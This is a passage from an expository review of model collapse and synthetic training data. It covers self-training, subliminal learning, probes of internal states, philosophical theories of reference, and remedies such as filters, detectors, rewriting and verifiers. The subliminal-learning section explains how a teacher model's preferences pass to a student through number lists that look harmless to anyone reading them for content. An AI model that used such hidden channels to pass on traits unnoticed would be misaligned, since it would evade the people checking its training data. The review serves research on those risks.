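Alemohammad and colleagues think that training a model on its own unfiltered text brings out abilities it already has but doesn't fully use, which would also explain why the gains were much narrower for Llama. The text can't have given the student any new information about the world, and training on it may even have removed some detail. In a related experiment, Pythia-6.9B trained on its own text and scored as well as before or better on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but the number of passages it could recite from its original training data fell from about 540 to 34. A model can lose the exact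 wording of a passage and still keep the facts in it. But when the data mention something only once, the model may lose both, and its scores on such tests would hardly change.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a kind of transfer they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue short lists of numbers, such as "192, 437, 362". They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining answers, leaving out the instruction about owls. When they ask the student in many different ways to name its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

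The effect can be large, but it is uneven. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher that favored wolves. The share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. When the student was tested without the system prompt used during fine-tuning, or any other system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), the share was only 12.9 percent.

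Feng and colleagues have shown that the effect also occurs without low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. Nief and colleagues had wrongly concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student named the cat 3 percent of the time if all its weights were trained, and 87 percent with the smallest possible add-on. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small add-on or a large dataset makes the lists hard to memorise, so the student learns a general shift towards cats, which is a simpler way to predict the lists.

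Transfer depends heavily on whether the teacher and student share a starting model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. They also proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher under certain conditions, whatever the outputs are about.

Tang and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference for an animal even if the two don't share starting weights. Using very small Pythia models, they counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97 percent of students did, and the favoured animal's probability typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19 percent did, and the typical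 rise was 0.8 points.

Training on the teacher's full probabilities weakens this dependence. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary passages and removed any that mentioned the chosen animal. They then trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same model. But a teacher that favours bears gives "bear" slightly more probability even where the word doesn't appear in the text, so the signal was not really hidden. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, most of the transfer disappeared.

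The signal is harder to find when the data is only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two proposals. In the first, the signal comes from the few positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. In the second, a model's words can become entangled, so that making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the student might pick up the signal. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal states in a nearly constant direction, and this has side effects on the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can best reproduce those side effects by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour owls. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's states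 while it wrote, the student barely picked up the preference. Another family of models represents owls by a different direction with different effects on numbers, so students from that family can't use the signal in the same way.

A single direction probably doesn't fully explain what a student takes from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. The best single direction they found raised it only to 48.8 percent, even though that direction was adjusted on the counting task itself.

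### What the numbers are about

Training on the lists of numbers changes what the student says about owls, even though nothing in the lists refers to owls. Training on a text can therefore transmit something the text is not about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that random numbers and gibberish worked better than medical text as inputs for passing on a teacher's bias. Someone who checks synthetic data by reading it for its subject matter will miss this kind of transfer, which is especially worrying when the data shapes a model's values.

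In Suppes's loose sense, the lists carry information about the teacher, not about owls. The teacher would have written slightly different numbers if the instruction had named cats, but the same numbers if all the world's owls had died the day before. So the student becomes more like its teacher without tracking owls any better. The student's word "owl" still refers to owls because the student borrowed that reference during pretraining. The later training changed only how readily the student uses the word and what it says with it.

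It isn't clear that the student acquires the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when the teacher favours an animal, the results can't show whether the student has acquired that preference or only the concept of the animal. A student that had only become more likely to mention owls would also name them when asked for its favourite animal.

### Style, skill and fact

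Training can also fail to transmit what a text is about. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The students copied ChatGPT's confident style well enough to impress human raters, but they gained little factual accuracy outside the kinds of questions in the training data. Many researchers took this to mean that imitation copies style more readily than knowledge.

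Later results support part of that conclusion. The models that Abreu and colleagues trained learned facts from text that stated them plainly and often. The harder case is knowledge that the teacher has but its text doesn't state.

Dubiński and colleagues tested such a case. They taught a teacher model an arbitrary rule, a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers removed anything that contained digits or mentioned the task. A student trained only on this text learned the style of the answers perfectly: it always answered the number task with four whole numbers, up from 0.1 percent of the time before training. But its answers were slightly less accurate than always giving the average answer.

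A second student learned from the same text and the teacher's probabilities for the 32 words the teacher rated most likely at each position, again without digits. Its answers accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for the best simple formula that ignored the network's curves. The student had therefore learned part of the rule itself, although the rule never appeared in its training material.

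Letter counting transferred through sampled text alone, probably because the student could already do it to some extent. It did not transfer to Nemotron, a model from another family. Nemotron's accuracy stayed below 10 percent, although direct training on the task raised it to 81 percent. Dubiński and colleagues tested skills, which a model uses repeatedly, but not single facts. If a teacher has learned that Tavo Merin has moved to Porto but never states it in its outputs, there is so far little reason to expect a student to learn it from the teacher's answers on other subjects.

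## Measuring whether concepts still track the world

A student model can copy its teacher's style closely and still learn few of the facts. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that the model's words and internal states still vary with the things they stand for. Researchers often measure writing quality anyway, because they need only sample text to do it. Testing whether the model still tracks the world also requires a record of how the world is and, ideally, how it has changed.

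### Predictable text and varied text

Perplexity on unseen human text averages over all tokens, and very few of them depend on any particular fact. Suppose a test text of 10,000 tokens names Tavo Merin's city once, and losing that fact lowers the probability a model gives the city from 0.9 to 0.02. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.9/0.02), or about 3.8 nats, but the perplexity of the whole text rises by only 0.04 percent.

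Perplexity can rank two models in the wrong order. In the smaller of Bhandari and Lingthep's medical models, perplexity rose by 9.8 under recursive training and by 11.9 in the control, which trained only on human answers. But a score for naming the same diseases as the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.10 under recursive training and by only 0.01 in the control. Repetition of three-token sequences hardly changed, but it had little room to rise because the researchers had blocked the models from repeating them.

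Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measure how varied a model's answers are. They put the same prompts to every generation, and a separate program, which never changes, turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar answers become nearby points. They then calculate

log det G = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ₃₈₄,

where each λ is the squared spread of the points in one of 384 perpendicular directions. To compare generations they use samples of the same size. The sum falls when answers become more alike, and it falls steeply if they stop varying in even a few directions.

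Gu and colleagues trained OPT-125m on its own continuations of technical documentation for 50 generations. The sum of the log variances over 384 directions fell by 151 when each generation restarted from the original weights, and by 1,537 when each continued from the previous generation's weights. If the drop is divided evenly among the directions, the variance in each shrank to about 67 percent of its original size in the first case and 2 percent in the second. A more conservative version of the measure, which allows for answers outside the sample, fell by only 2 in the second case, so the result depends heavily on the formula.

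The 384 numbers come from the separate program's encoding of the answers, not from the model's internal states, although Gu and colleagues describe the measure as tracking the model's "representation space". The measure therefore works on models whose weights are secret. It also means a model could swap elms and beeches in every answer, or put everyone in the wrong city, without much changing the size of the cloud of points.

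Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, look at the model's probabilities instead. They give it the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 human documents and record the probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens. They measure how concentrated these are with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the tokens are equally probable and close to 1 if a single token has nearly all the probability. They also measure the share of prompts for which one token has a probability above 0.99. Both measures rose over ten rounds in which Llama 2 trained on its own continuations. For a prompt ending in "In this", the word "paper" was at first only slightly more probable than the alternatives, but by the tenth round it had almost all the probability. The variety of words in the model's text fell by only about 7.5 percent, while its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for sentences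 fell by about 23 percent.

High confidence is a fault only when several continuations are reasonable. A model that has learned where Tavo Merin lives should give one city nearly all the probability after "Tavo Merin lives in". By these measures, that would be a sign of collapse, and a model that had lost the fact would appear less collapsed. Gambetta and colleagues also note that repeated training on the same human documents can have similar effects, so a rising score doesn't show that synthetic data is the cause.

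One method chooses training documents by their "surplexity", the perplexity of a document for the model in question. For the original Llama 2, surplexity was 1.6 for one Wikipedia passage and 44.5 for one scientific abstract. But a document can surprise a model because it contains news or because it is false. Surplexity doesn't distinguish a notice that the Penny Bridge has closed from a claim that it is made of cheese.

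### Facts that change, and trees that look alike

Testing each generation on questions with known answers comes closer to measuring whether its concepts track the world. It is better to score common and rare subjects separately, because a lineage loses rare facts first and the overall average may hardly change. But if the facts never change, a high score shows only that the lineage has kept what it once learned. Le therefore moved his invented people between cities and counted outdated answers as a separate category.

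Even when the facts change, answers can track them and still be wrong, as happened when the highway office's software swapped "open" and "closed". Mutual information would still detect the tracking, because it measures how much the answers vary with the state of the bridge, not whether they match it.

The same quantity can measure how well a model separates similar things. Suppose that half of a set of passages describe elms and half describe beeches, without naming the tree, and that an evaluator tries to tell from the model's internal state which tree a passage is about. If the reading is right with probability p for both trees, it carries

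I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. For p = 0.9 this is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or 0.53 bits. For p = 0.7 it is 1 − 0.360 − 0.521, or 0.12 bits.

| Readings that are right | Information about which tree |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |

A drop in accuracy from 90 to 70 percent therefore removes more than three-quarters of the information. (A reading that is right only 10 percent of the time carries as much as one that is right 90 percent of the time, because anyone who knew this could reverse it. Strictly, these figures are minimums for the state, since a better method might read more from it.)

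None of this has to affect the model's fluency. The sentence "The elm has smooth grey bark" is false, because it describes beech bark, but it is grammatical and contains no unusual words. A model that had begun to confuse the two trees could write such sentences while its text kept the same perplexity and variety as before.

The calculation assumes that the test contains equal numbers of elm and beech passages. If 95 percent of the passages were about elms, a model that always answered "elm" would be right 95 percent of the time, but its answers would carry no information. Almost any model can tell an elm from a teapot, so the useful pairs are ones that a lineage is likely to merge, such as Ida Maren and her cousin. The passages should also describe typical elms and beeches, since Zhang and colleagues' classifier kept finding many "bags" after typical bags had become scarce.

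### Reading quantities from internal states

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a quantity from a model's internal states. A linear probe predicts it with a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test them on others. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) compares linear probes with non-linear ones, because a large gap would suggest that the information is present in a more complex form. For a quantity such as latitude, the usual score is R², the share of its variation that the predictions account for.

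Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of almost 40,000 places and recovered their coordinates with an R² of about 0.9. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words a word tends to occur near. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Using vectors for the places' Wikipedia articles gave 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Some of the clues to location have little to do with geography. For example, the names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

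Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding doesn't by itself show that a model has an internal map. That seems right, but tracking doesn't require a map. An internal state that varies with a place's country still tracks the country, even if it varies only because of the words that usually surround the place's name.

His figures show a different problem with measuring tracking. A predictor that knew only each place's country, and placed it at that country's average position, would have an R² of 0.96. So a lineage could lose all information about where towns lie within their countries, and its probe score might hardly fall. Errors in kilometres are more informative. The median error was 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors and 758 km for Llama-2-7B, a much bigger difference than the R² scores suggest. Even Llama's states gave a poor ordering of places within a country, with a correlation of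 only 0.36 for latitude.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already gives, such as the letter sequences in a place name. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the whole input. The useful figure is then

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Letter sequences alone set a floor of R² 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for places in the United States. On these two sets, the Llama probes covered 63 to 77 percent of the distance from that floor to a perfect score. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33, and the published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 were no better, given the margin of error. Othello-GPT did well, with a linear probe identifying squares as "mine", "yours" or empty with 99 percent accuracy, against a floor of 81 percent.

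The ceiling matters most when an evaluator compares generations, because a lower score can reflect less informative data rather than damage to the model. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies and then gave them noisier studies. The probe's score for one important quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the noisier data contained less to recover. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four-fifths of the available distance. The same could happen if an evaluator probed each generation on its own writing, so every generation should process the same human-written test text.

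In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations on each model's own text and examined their internal states. A matched control received the same amount of fresh human text. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times the control's and Gemma's was 1.46 times. The team read the internal states with sparse autoencoders, which represent a state as a long list of features. Most features are zero at any one time, and many respond to something recognisable.

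An autoencoder fitted to the original model described later generations worse and worse, compared with the control. Most of the gap disappeared when the autoencoder was refitted to each generation, so much of the apparent damage came from using the original autoencoder on states that had shifted. In Pythia, probes limited to a few features still did worse than in the control after refitting, but probes that used all the features did about as well. The information was still there but was spread across more features. Gemma's late layers shifted far more than its early ones, but after refitting there was no consistent loss of this kind. Each lineage was a single training run, so some of the difference between the models may be chance.

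An evaluator should therefore refit the probe for each generation. But these probes tested only whether the states still respond to properties of the model's input text. A model could pass such a test on a passage about a closed bridge and still answer that the Penny Bridge is open.

A probe and the model's own answer may also disagree. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in the internal states that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Using this direction to answer yes-or-no questions was 4 percent more accurate on average than asking the models, and it still worked when prompts led the models to answer wrongly. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributes many such mismatches to the probe and the model reaching answers in different ways, not to hidden knowledge in the model. *Do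 Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not, and cites evidence that truth probes trained on one kind of task fail on very different ones. So it would be rash to assume that a lineage that gives bad answers still represents the correct ones internally.

### Changing the states

A probe can extract information that the model never uses. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that best encoded distance in time were almost entirely different from the ones that used it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two precautions. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels, and a probe that does well on these is probably memorising words. They can also remove the direction that the probe relies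 on and see whether the model performs worse.

Researchers can also replace a model's internal states with states from a different situation. When *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) did this with spatial situations, the model's answers shifted to fit the new situation. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on orientation tasks by 29 percent, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference. Replacing states had the most effect in the middle layers and little in the final ones. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) also reports the strongest effects in middle layers.

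Interventions on a model's state test whether the state affects the answer, but not whether it tracks changes in the world. Suppose a lineage received no fresh data after Merin left Leeds. Replacing the model's state for Leeds with its state for Porto may well change its answer about where he lives. That would show that the model uses the state, even though the state didn't change when Merin moved. To test tracking, an evaluator also needs to change a fact and check whether the state changes.

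### Does the student follow the world or its teacher?

To test whether a student model follows the world or its teacher's text, an evaluator needs cases where the teacher is wrong, because a correct answer fits both explanations when the teacher is right. The evaluator can sort the student's answers in those cases into true answers, answers that repeat the teacher's error, and other answers.

*Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations* (2019) counts how often student models repeat their teacher's mistakes when judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The teacher was wrong about 3,463 pairs. A student trained to match the teacher's internal states got more of these pairs wrong than a student trained only on the teacher's probabilities, even though the first student had a higher overall score. The overall score alone would not have shown how closely that student followed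 the teacher's mistakes.

For internal states, the evaluator can train a latitude probe only on cities that the teacher placed correctly, so that the probe's training can't favour either the world or the teacher. The next step is to use it on cities that the teacher misplaced. If the teacher's text puts Paris at 44 degrees north and it is really at 48.9, a reading near 44 follows the teacher. Over many misplaced cities, the evaluator can fit

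reading = a × true latitude + b × teacher's latitude + c

and compare a with b.

If the student's representations seem to track the world rather than the teacher's errors, the student may have learned where Paris is during its own pretraining, or worked it out from other, correct sentences by the teacher. Testing new facts avoids the first possibility, and choosing facts that don't follow from one another avoids the second. Planting errors may also change more of the model than intended. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which studied models fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in some contexts, warns that the fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's ordinary workings.

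A result in favour of the teacher doesn't show that the student's state is *about* the teacher's text. The weather log followed a faulty thermometer but was still about the air temperature, because its function was to record that temperature.

### An experiment with lockers

One experiment could combine these tests. The names of Le's invented people refer to nobody, so it would use real objects instead. Suppose researchers give made-up names to 1,000 lockers in a warehouse and put one of ten objects in each, chosen at random. Every month they pick 100 lockers at random and change what is inside, and people who look into the lockers write descriptions. Three series of models then learn from different text:

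- The main lineage trains on a mixture of new human descriptions and the previous model's text.
- The control trains on the same amount of text each month, all of it by people.
- The closed lineage gets no human text after the first month.

The closed lineage can be used to check the measures. It can't track any later change, so if it seems to, either information is leaking in or the measure is faulty. The researchers choose each locker's contents at random, so its name provides no clue to what is inside, and the baseline for a probe is chance.

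The researchers also change the object named in the previous model's text for 50 of the lockers they have just refilled. The new name matches neither the locker's current contents nor its old ones. A model's answer about such a locker therefore shows whether it relied on the new human descriptions, the previous model's altered text, or something it had learned earlier.

Each month they question every model about every locker. They also fit a new probe to half the lockers, test it on the other half, and swap internal states between lockers to see whether the answers change to match.

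With ten equally likely objects, perfect tracking amounts to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per locker. Estimates from limited data come out slightly too high. With 1,000 lockers, even answers unrelated to the contents would appear to carry about 0.06 bits. The researchers can estimate this excess by shuffling the answers and recalculating, then subtract it. They would also need several runs of each series, because they can't tell from one run how much of a difference is due to chance.

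### What the scores would mean for reference

The philosophical theories differ over what such results would imply. The table lists the conclusions each theory's defenders seem committed to, although they were not discussing these tests.

| Theory | Nearly all answers about a thing are false | The model cannot separate elms from beeches | The student follows the teacher's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
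| Description theory | The name refers to whatever fits, or to nothing | The words no longer have separate referents | The name refers to whatever fits the teacher's description |
| Kripke | Same referent | Same two referents | Same referent, and the student is wrong about it |
| Evans (1973) | Same referent, unless most of the information comes from something else | Unsettled if information from the two has mixed evenly | Same referent, if the teacher's information came mostly from it |
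| Devitt | Same referent, unless new grounding events outweigh the old | Same two referents | Same referent |
| Fodor, for internal states | Same content, if other causes still depend on the right one | No definite content | The content may be the teacher's text |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, for internal states | Same content, if the state still carries the information and has that function | No separate content for each tree | Depends on what training selected for |
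| *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* | Depends on how much of the pattern of use survives | The words lose much of what kept their referents apart | Same referent, if the rest of the pattern survives |

No result would refute any of these theories. If a later model scored zero on telling elms from beeches, a follower of Kripke would say that its words "elm" and "beech" still refer to different trees, and a description theorist would disagree.

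On Kripke's view, no behavioural score could measure reference itself, because a score depends on the weights and the test, while reference also depends on where the name came from. Suppose two lockers, "Vellin" and "Orsk", both contain lamps, and people swap the name plates and from then on use each name for the other locker. The control learns the new use from them, while the closed lineage keeps the old one. If the two series happened to end with identical weights, every question, probe and intervention would give the same result for both. Yet "Vellin" would refer to one locker in the control's text and to the other in the closed lineage's.

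High scores aren't necessary for reference either. Putnam described his concepts of elm and beech as containing nothing that distinguished the two trees, yet he could still refer to each. Lederman and Mahowald's test of causal sensitivity is also behavioural, but it bears on whether a model's text is meaningful at all, not on which thing a name refers to.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* is more favourable to behavioural tests. It argues that we judge who other people are referring to from how they distinguish cases, accept corrections and return to a topic, since we never inspect their private links between words and things. On that view, tests of separation and correction are the ordinary evidence for reference, for models as well as for people. Even good evidence can mislead, though, as it would in the lockers case.

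No published study appears to measure reference itself across a lineage, as opposed to accuracy or changes in internal states. Gupte and colleagues come closest, but their method would give the same result for both of the identical locker models. A study on Kripke's terms would establish, much as a historian would, which documents a model learned a name from, who or what wrote them, and whether they trace back to people who dealt with the bearer. The model's behaviour could suggest where to look. For example, a model that credits Ida Maren with both organs and bees may have merged two women. Confirming this would require the documents, because the weights don't record where a name came from.

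## What fresh data, filters and checks restore

A lineage of models that has lost information about something in the world can recover it only from a source outside the lineage, because by the data processing inequality, sorting or rewording its own text can't add information about the world. Any remedy should therefore be judged by where its information comes from. It may bring in facts about the bridge or the boardwalk, or it may only make the training text look more like ordinary writing.

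Fresh text supplies new facts. In Le's world of invented people, when one person in ten moved each generation, raising the share of fresh text from 10 to 50 percent increased the share of people placed correctly from 8 to 29 percent for restarted models and from 24 to 68 percent for models that inherited their weights. The inheriting models' stale answers fell only from 9 to 7 percent, so nearly all of their gain came from reducing other errors. Keeping the original data in the pool protects the facts it recorded but adds no new ones.

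Developers often can't tell which text is fresh. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sorts examples into two classes. Every round adds new examples to a pool, some with the true label and the rest with the previous model's label, and nothing marks which is which. The learner then picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the whole pool. Once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model, this procedure can get permanently stuck with some error. Suppose the model supplies 60 percent of the labels and wrongly labels a certain kind of elm as a beech. Then 60 percent of the labels for those elms are wrong, and a rule that follows the majority will repeat the mistake.

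Amin and colleagues also constructed procedures that, given unlimited computing time, reach the correct rule however large the synthetic share is. The learner can consult the earlier models, which helps because any label that differs from the previous model's answer must have come from the world, and in this setting labels from the world are always right. People on the real web make mistakes, so a sentence that contradicts the previous model's answer is much weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

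### Telling fresh text from synthetic

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or revised. They ran two detectors on a sample of more than five million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6 percent on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5 percent on the least central.

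This is a share of pages, not words, and it doesn't measure how much of the web has stopped providing fresh data. A clerk at the highway office may ask a model to tidy up a notice about the Penny Bridge, and the notice will still contain new information about the bridge. A person may also type out what a chatbot told her, which no detector would flag. The pattern across sites is more worrying than the total, because the least central sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, who may be the only people writing about a particular boardwalk.

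One approach is to screen a collection of text before training on it. SynthSentry, the tool that Myakala and colleagues built, measures three things: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls off, and how much three small models disagree about how predictable the text is. If f is the list of these three measurements, μ their average in text from before generative AI, and Σ a matrix recording how they vary together, the score is

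s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

the distance from typical clean text. Some human writing is far from typical too. With a simple way of setting the threshold, the tool wrongly flagged 21 percent of clean samples in the styles of legal, clinical and encyclopedic writing, when the target was 5 percent. A better calibration brought the rate down to between 4 and 7 percent in every domain.

The tests were very small. In the fine-tuning test where synthetic text did no harm, the researchers had mixed it with statements of eight invented facts. They also tried removing the most suspicious portions of the collection in stages. When they had removed three-quarters of it, they began deleting statements of the facts as well, and recall fell from 100 to 75 percent with one kind of synthetic text and from 88 to 63 percent with the other. Watermarks, signals that developers build into a model's output, make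 detection easier, but only for models whose developers use them.

Detection can show whether a model wrote a sentence, but not whether the sentence is true. Removing synthetic text adds no fresh data, but it can still help. If a training set contains ninety old model-written sentences that describe the Penny Bridge as open and one notice of its closure, removing the ninety can give the notice more influence on what the model learns.

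### Filters that prefer ordinary text

Without records of where text came from, developers may fall back on keeping whatever reads well. Le tested several such filters. In one test, each generation of OPT-125m produced twice as much text as the next one needed, and he kept either the half to which the model assigned the highest probability or a random half. After ten generations, coverage of rare words was 0.57 of its original level with the random half, about the same as with no filter, and 0.05 with the most probable half. Keeping the most probable half also reduced the variety of the models' writing, to 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940.

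Even a filter's mild preference can do a lot of damage when it is applied in every generation. Suppose the filter keeps half of all sentences but only a quarter of those that mention the boardwalk Heron Loop, because the name is unusual. Heron Loop's share of the text then halves each generation, and after ten generations it is less than a thousandth of its original size. Random selection would leave the expected share unchanged.

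Le calls filters of this kind conformist, after people who copy whatever is common. He says what matters is whether a filter's criterion draws on the world or on resemblance to what the system already has. One of his own results suggests a small amendment. With his simple word-counting models, he also scored sentences by their likelihood under a reference model trained on human text that was never used to train the lineage. Although this filter drew on outside information, only 0.02 of the rare-word coverage remained after twelve generations, compared with 0.20 for a random half. It used the human text only to measure how ordinary a sentence was, so it could not identify unusual sentences that were true.

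Favouring rare words doesn't solve the problem either. Le tried a filter that did this, only on the simple models, and it kept 56% of the rare words on Darwin's book. But perplexity on human text grew by a factor of 12.3, compared with 7.7 for a random half, because the filter also kept the errors around the rare words. It favours misspelled names as well as obscure ones, since both are rare. Le also mentions work in which selecting text with a machine-writing detector prevented collapse. He suggests that such a detector acts a little like his rare-word filter, because it penalises the features that models overuse.

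Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, selected synthetic documents whose word patterns matched those of human text. A small model trained on this selection did about as well as one trained on unselected synthetic text. They applied the filter once, whereas a similar criterion applied at every generation in Le's lineages removed nearly all of the rare words.

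### Rewriting a source

A model can also rewrite a document that somebody else wrote. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes this from textbook-style synthetic data, which a model composes without rewriting a source document. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), rewriting became the dominant way of making synthetic pretraining data that year, and the developers of Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 were among those who reported using it or gaining from it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a collection of rewritten documents containing 486 billion tokens.

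Rewriting current documents can help the next model keep track of changes in the world. If the highway office announces that the Penny Bridge has closed, a faithful rewrite of the announcement passes that news to the next model, even though a model wrote every word of it. A textbook passage about local bridges, written only from what its author had learned before the closure, would leave the news out. Rewriting can also protect rare facts. If a fact about an obscure subject would appear once, on average, in the next sample, having a model write five versions of each document on such subjects should make it appear about five times. The chance that the fact is absent then falls from 37 percent to about 0.7 percent. The extra versions add no information, but they make the existing information less likely to be lost.

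The weak point is the rewriter, because its weights already favour some answers. If it learned in training that the bridge is open, it may change the notice to say so. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) addresses this with a reward for faithfulness, so that the new text reflects its source "rather than the generator's distilled knowledge", but even a perfectly faithful rewriter copies the source's mistakes.

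Zhu and colleagues tried a much lighter edit. A model reads human text and resamples only the tokens to which it gives a probability above 0.99. Everything else, including surprising tokens such as an obscure name, stays as the person wrote it. For linear regression, they proved that the error stays below twice the first model's error, however many rounds of editing follow. But if the new tokens are drawn from the same probabilities, more than 99 percent of them will match the old ones, so the method's safety comes mainly from keeping human text. The reported gains were modest, for example from 56.0 to 56.5 on a set of biomedical tests with Llama-3-8B.

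### What a verifier knows

A verifier accepts or rejects synthetic data before training. If it has information that the line of models lacks, its decisions add that information to the training data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when the verifier is somewhat wrong. In each of many rounds, a model estimates some quantities and generates data from its estimate, the verifier rejects data too far from what it predicts, and the model learns from the rest.

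Suppose, with invented numbers, that Heron Loop is 1,000 metres long and a warden who checks the text believes it is 1,020. The first model's estimate is 990. If each round of checking halves the distance between the model's figure and the warden's, the estimates run as follows:

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 m | 10 m |
| 1 | 1,005 m | 5 m |
| 2 | 1,012.5 m | 12.5 m |
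| 3 | 1,016.25 m | 16.25 m |
| In the long run | 1,020 m | 20 m |

Checking synthetic data with a verifier helps at first but can eventually leave the model worse than when it started. Yi and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with growing batches of synthetic data, the estimate converges to what they call the verifier's knowledge center. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the endpoint. The early gains come from reducing random error, and they last only if the verifier is unbiased or closer to the truth than the first model was.

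Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own output that a verifier rated most realistic. With the best verifier, which was trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image error, close to the 17.6 of one trained directly on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer images, it levelled off early or got worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved over the first rounds, but there the researchers picked the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. In both cases the improvement came from human data that was available to the verifier but not to the generator.

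So a second model from the same lineage is a poor verifier of facts, though it may help with grammar. A verifier can also go out of date. If it learned Tavo Merin's address before he moved from Leeds to Porto, it will accept the old address and reject the current one, and every round of checking will entrench the mistake. And if no model in the lineage ever writes that Merin lives in Porto, a verifier that can only accept or reject answers can't supply the correct one. Le calls a filter "critical" only if it tests a copy against the world and replaces the copy if it fails. He expects these filters to work best, but the evidence he cites comes from other people's experiments.

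### Proofs that a computer has checked

Developers can check some outcomes without a knowledgeable judge. They can run a program against tests, or wait until Friday to see whether the Penny Bridge opens as a model predicted. These checks cover only the outcome, so they can miss bad reasoning that led to a right answer. Mathematical proof is the strongest case because a program can check every step.

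Lean, a proof assistant, checks proofs written in a formal language. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a training loop that began with 145,000 proofs. In each round, a model writes four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean discards the ones that fail. The developers then train the model on the shortest survivor if it is at least a fifth shorter than the proof it replaces. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an earlier case, GPT-f, a prover that OpenAI retrained on its own verified proofs. It raised the share of theorems proved in one large library from the previous best of 21 percent to about 57 percent.

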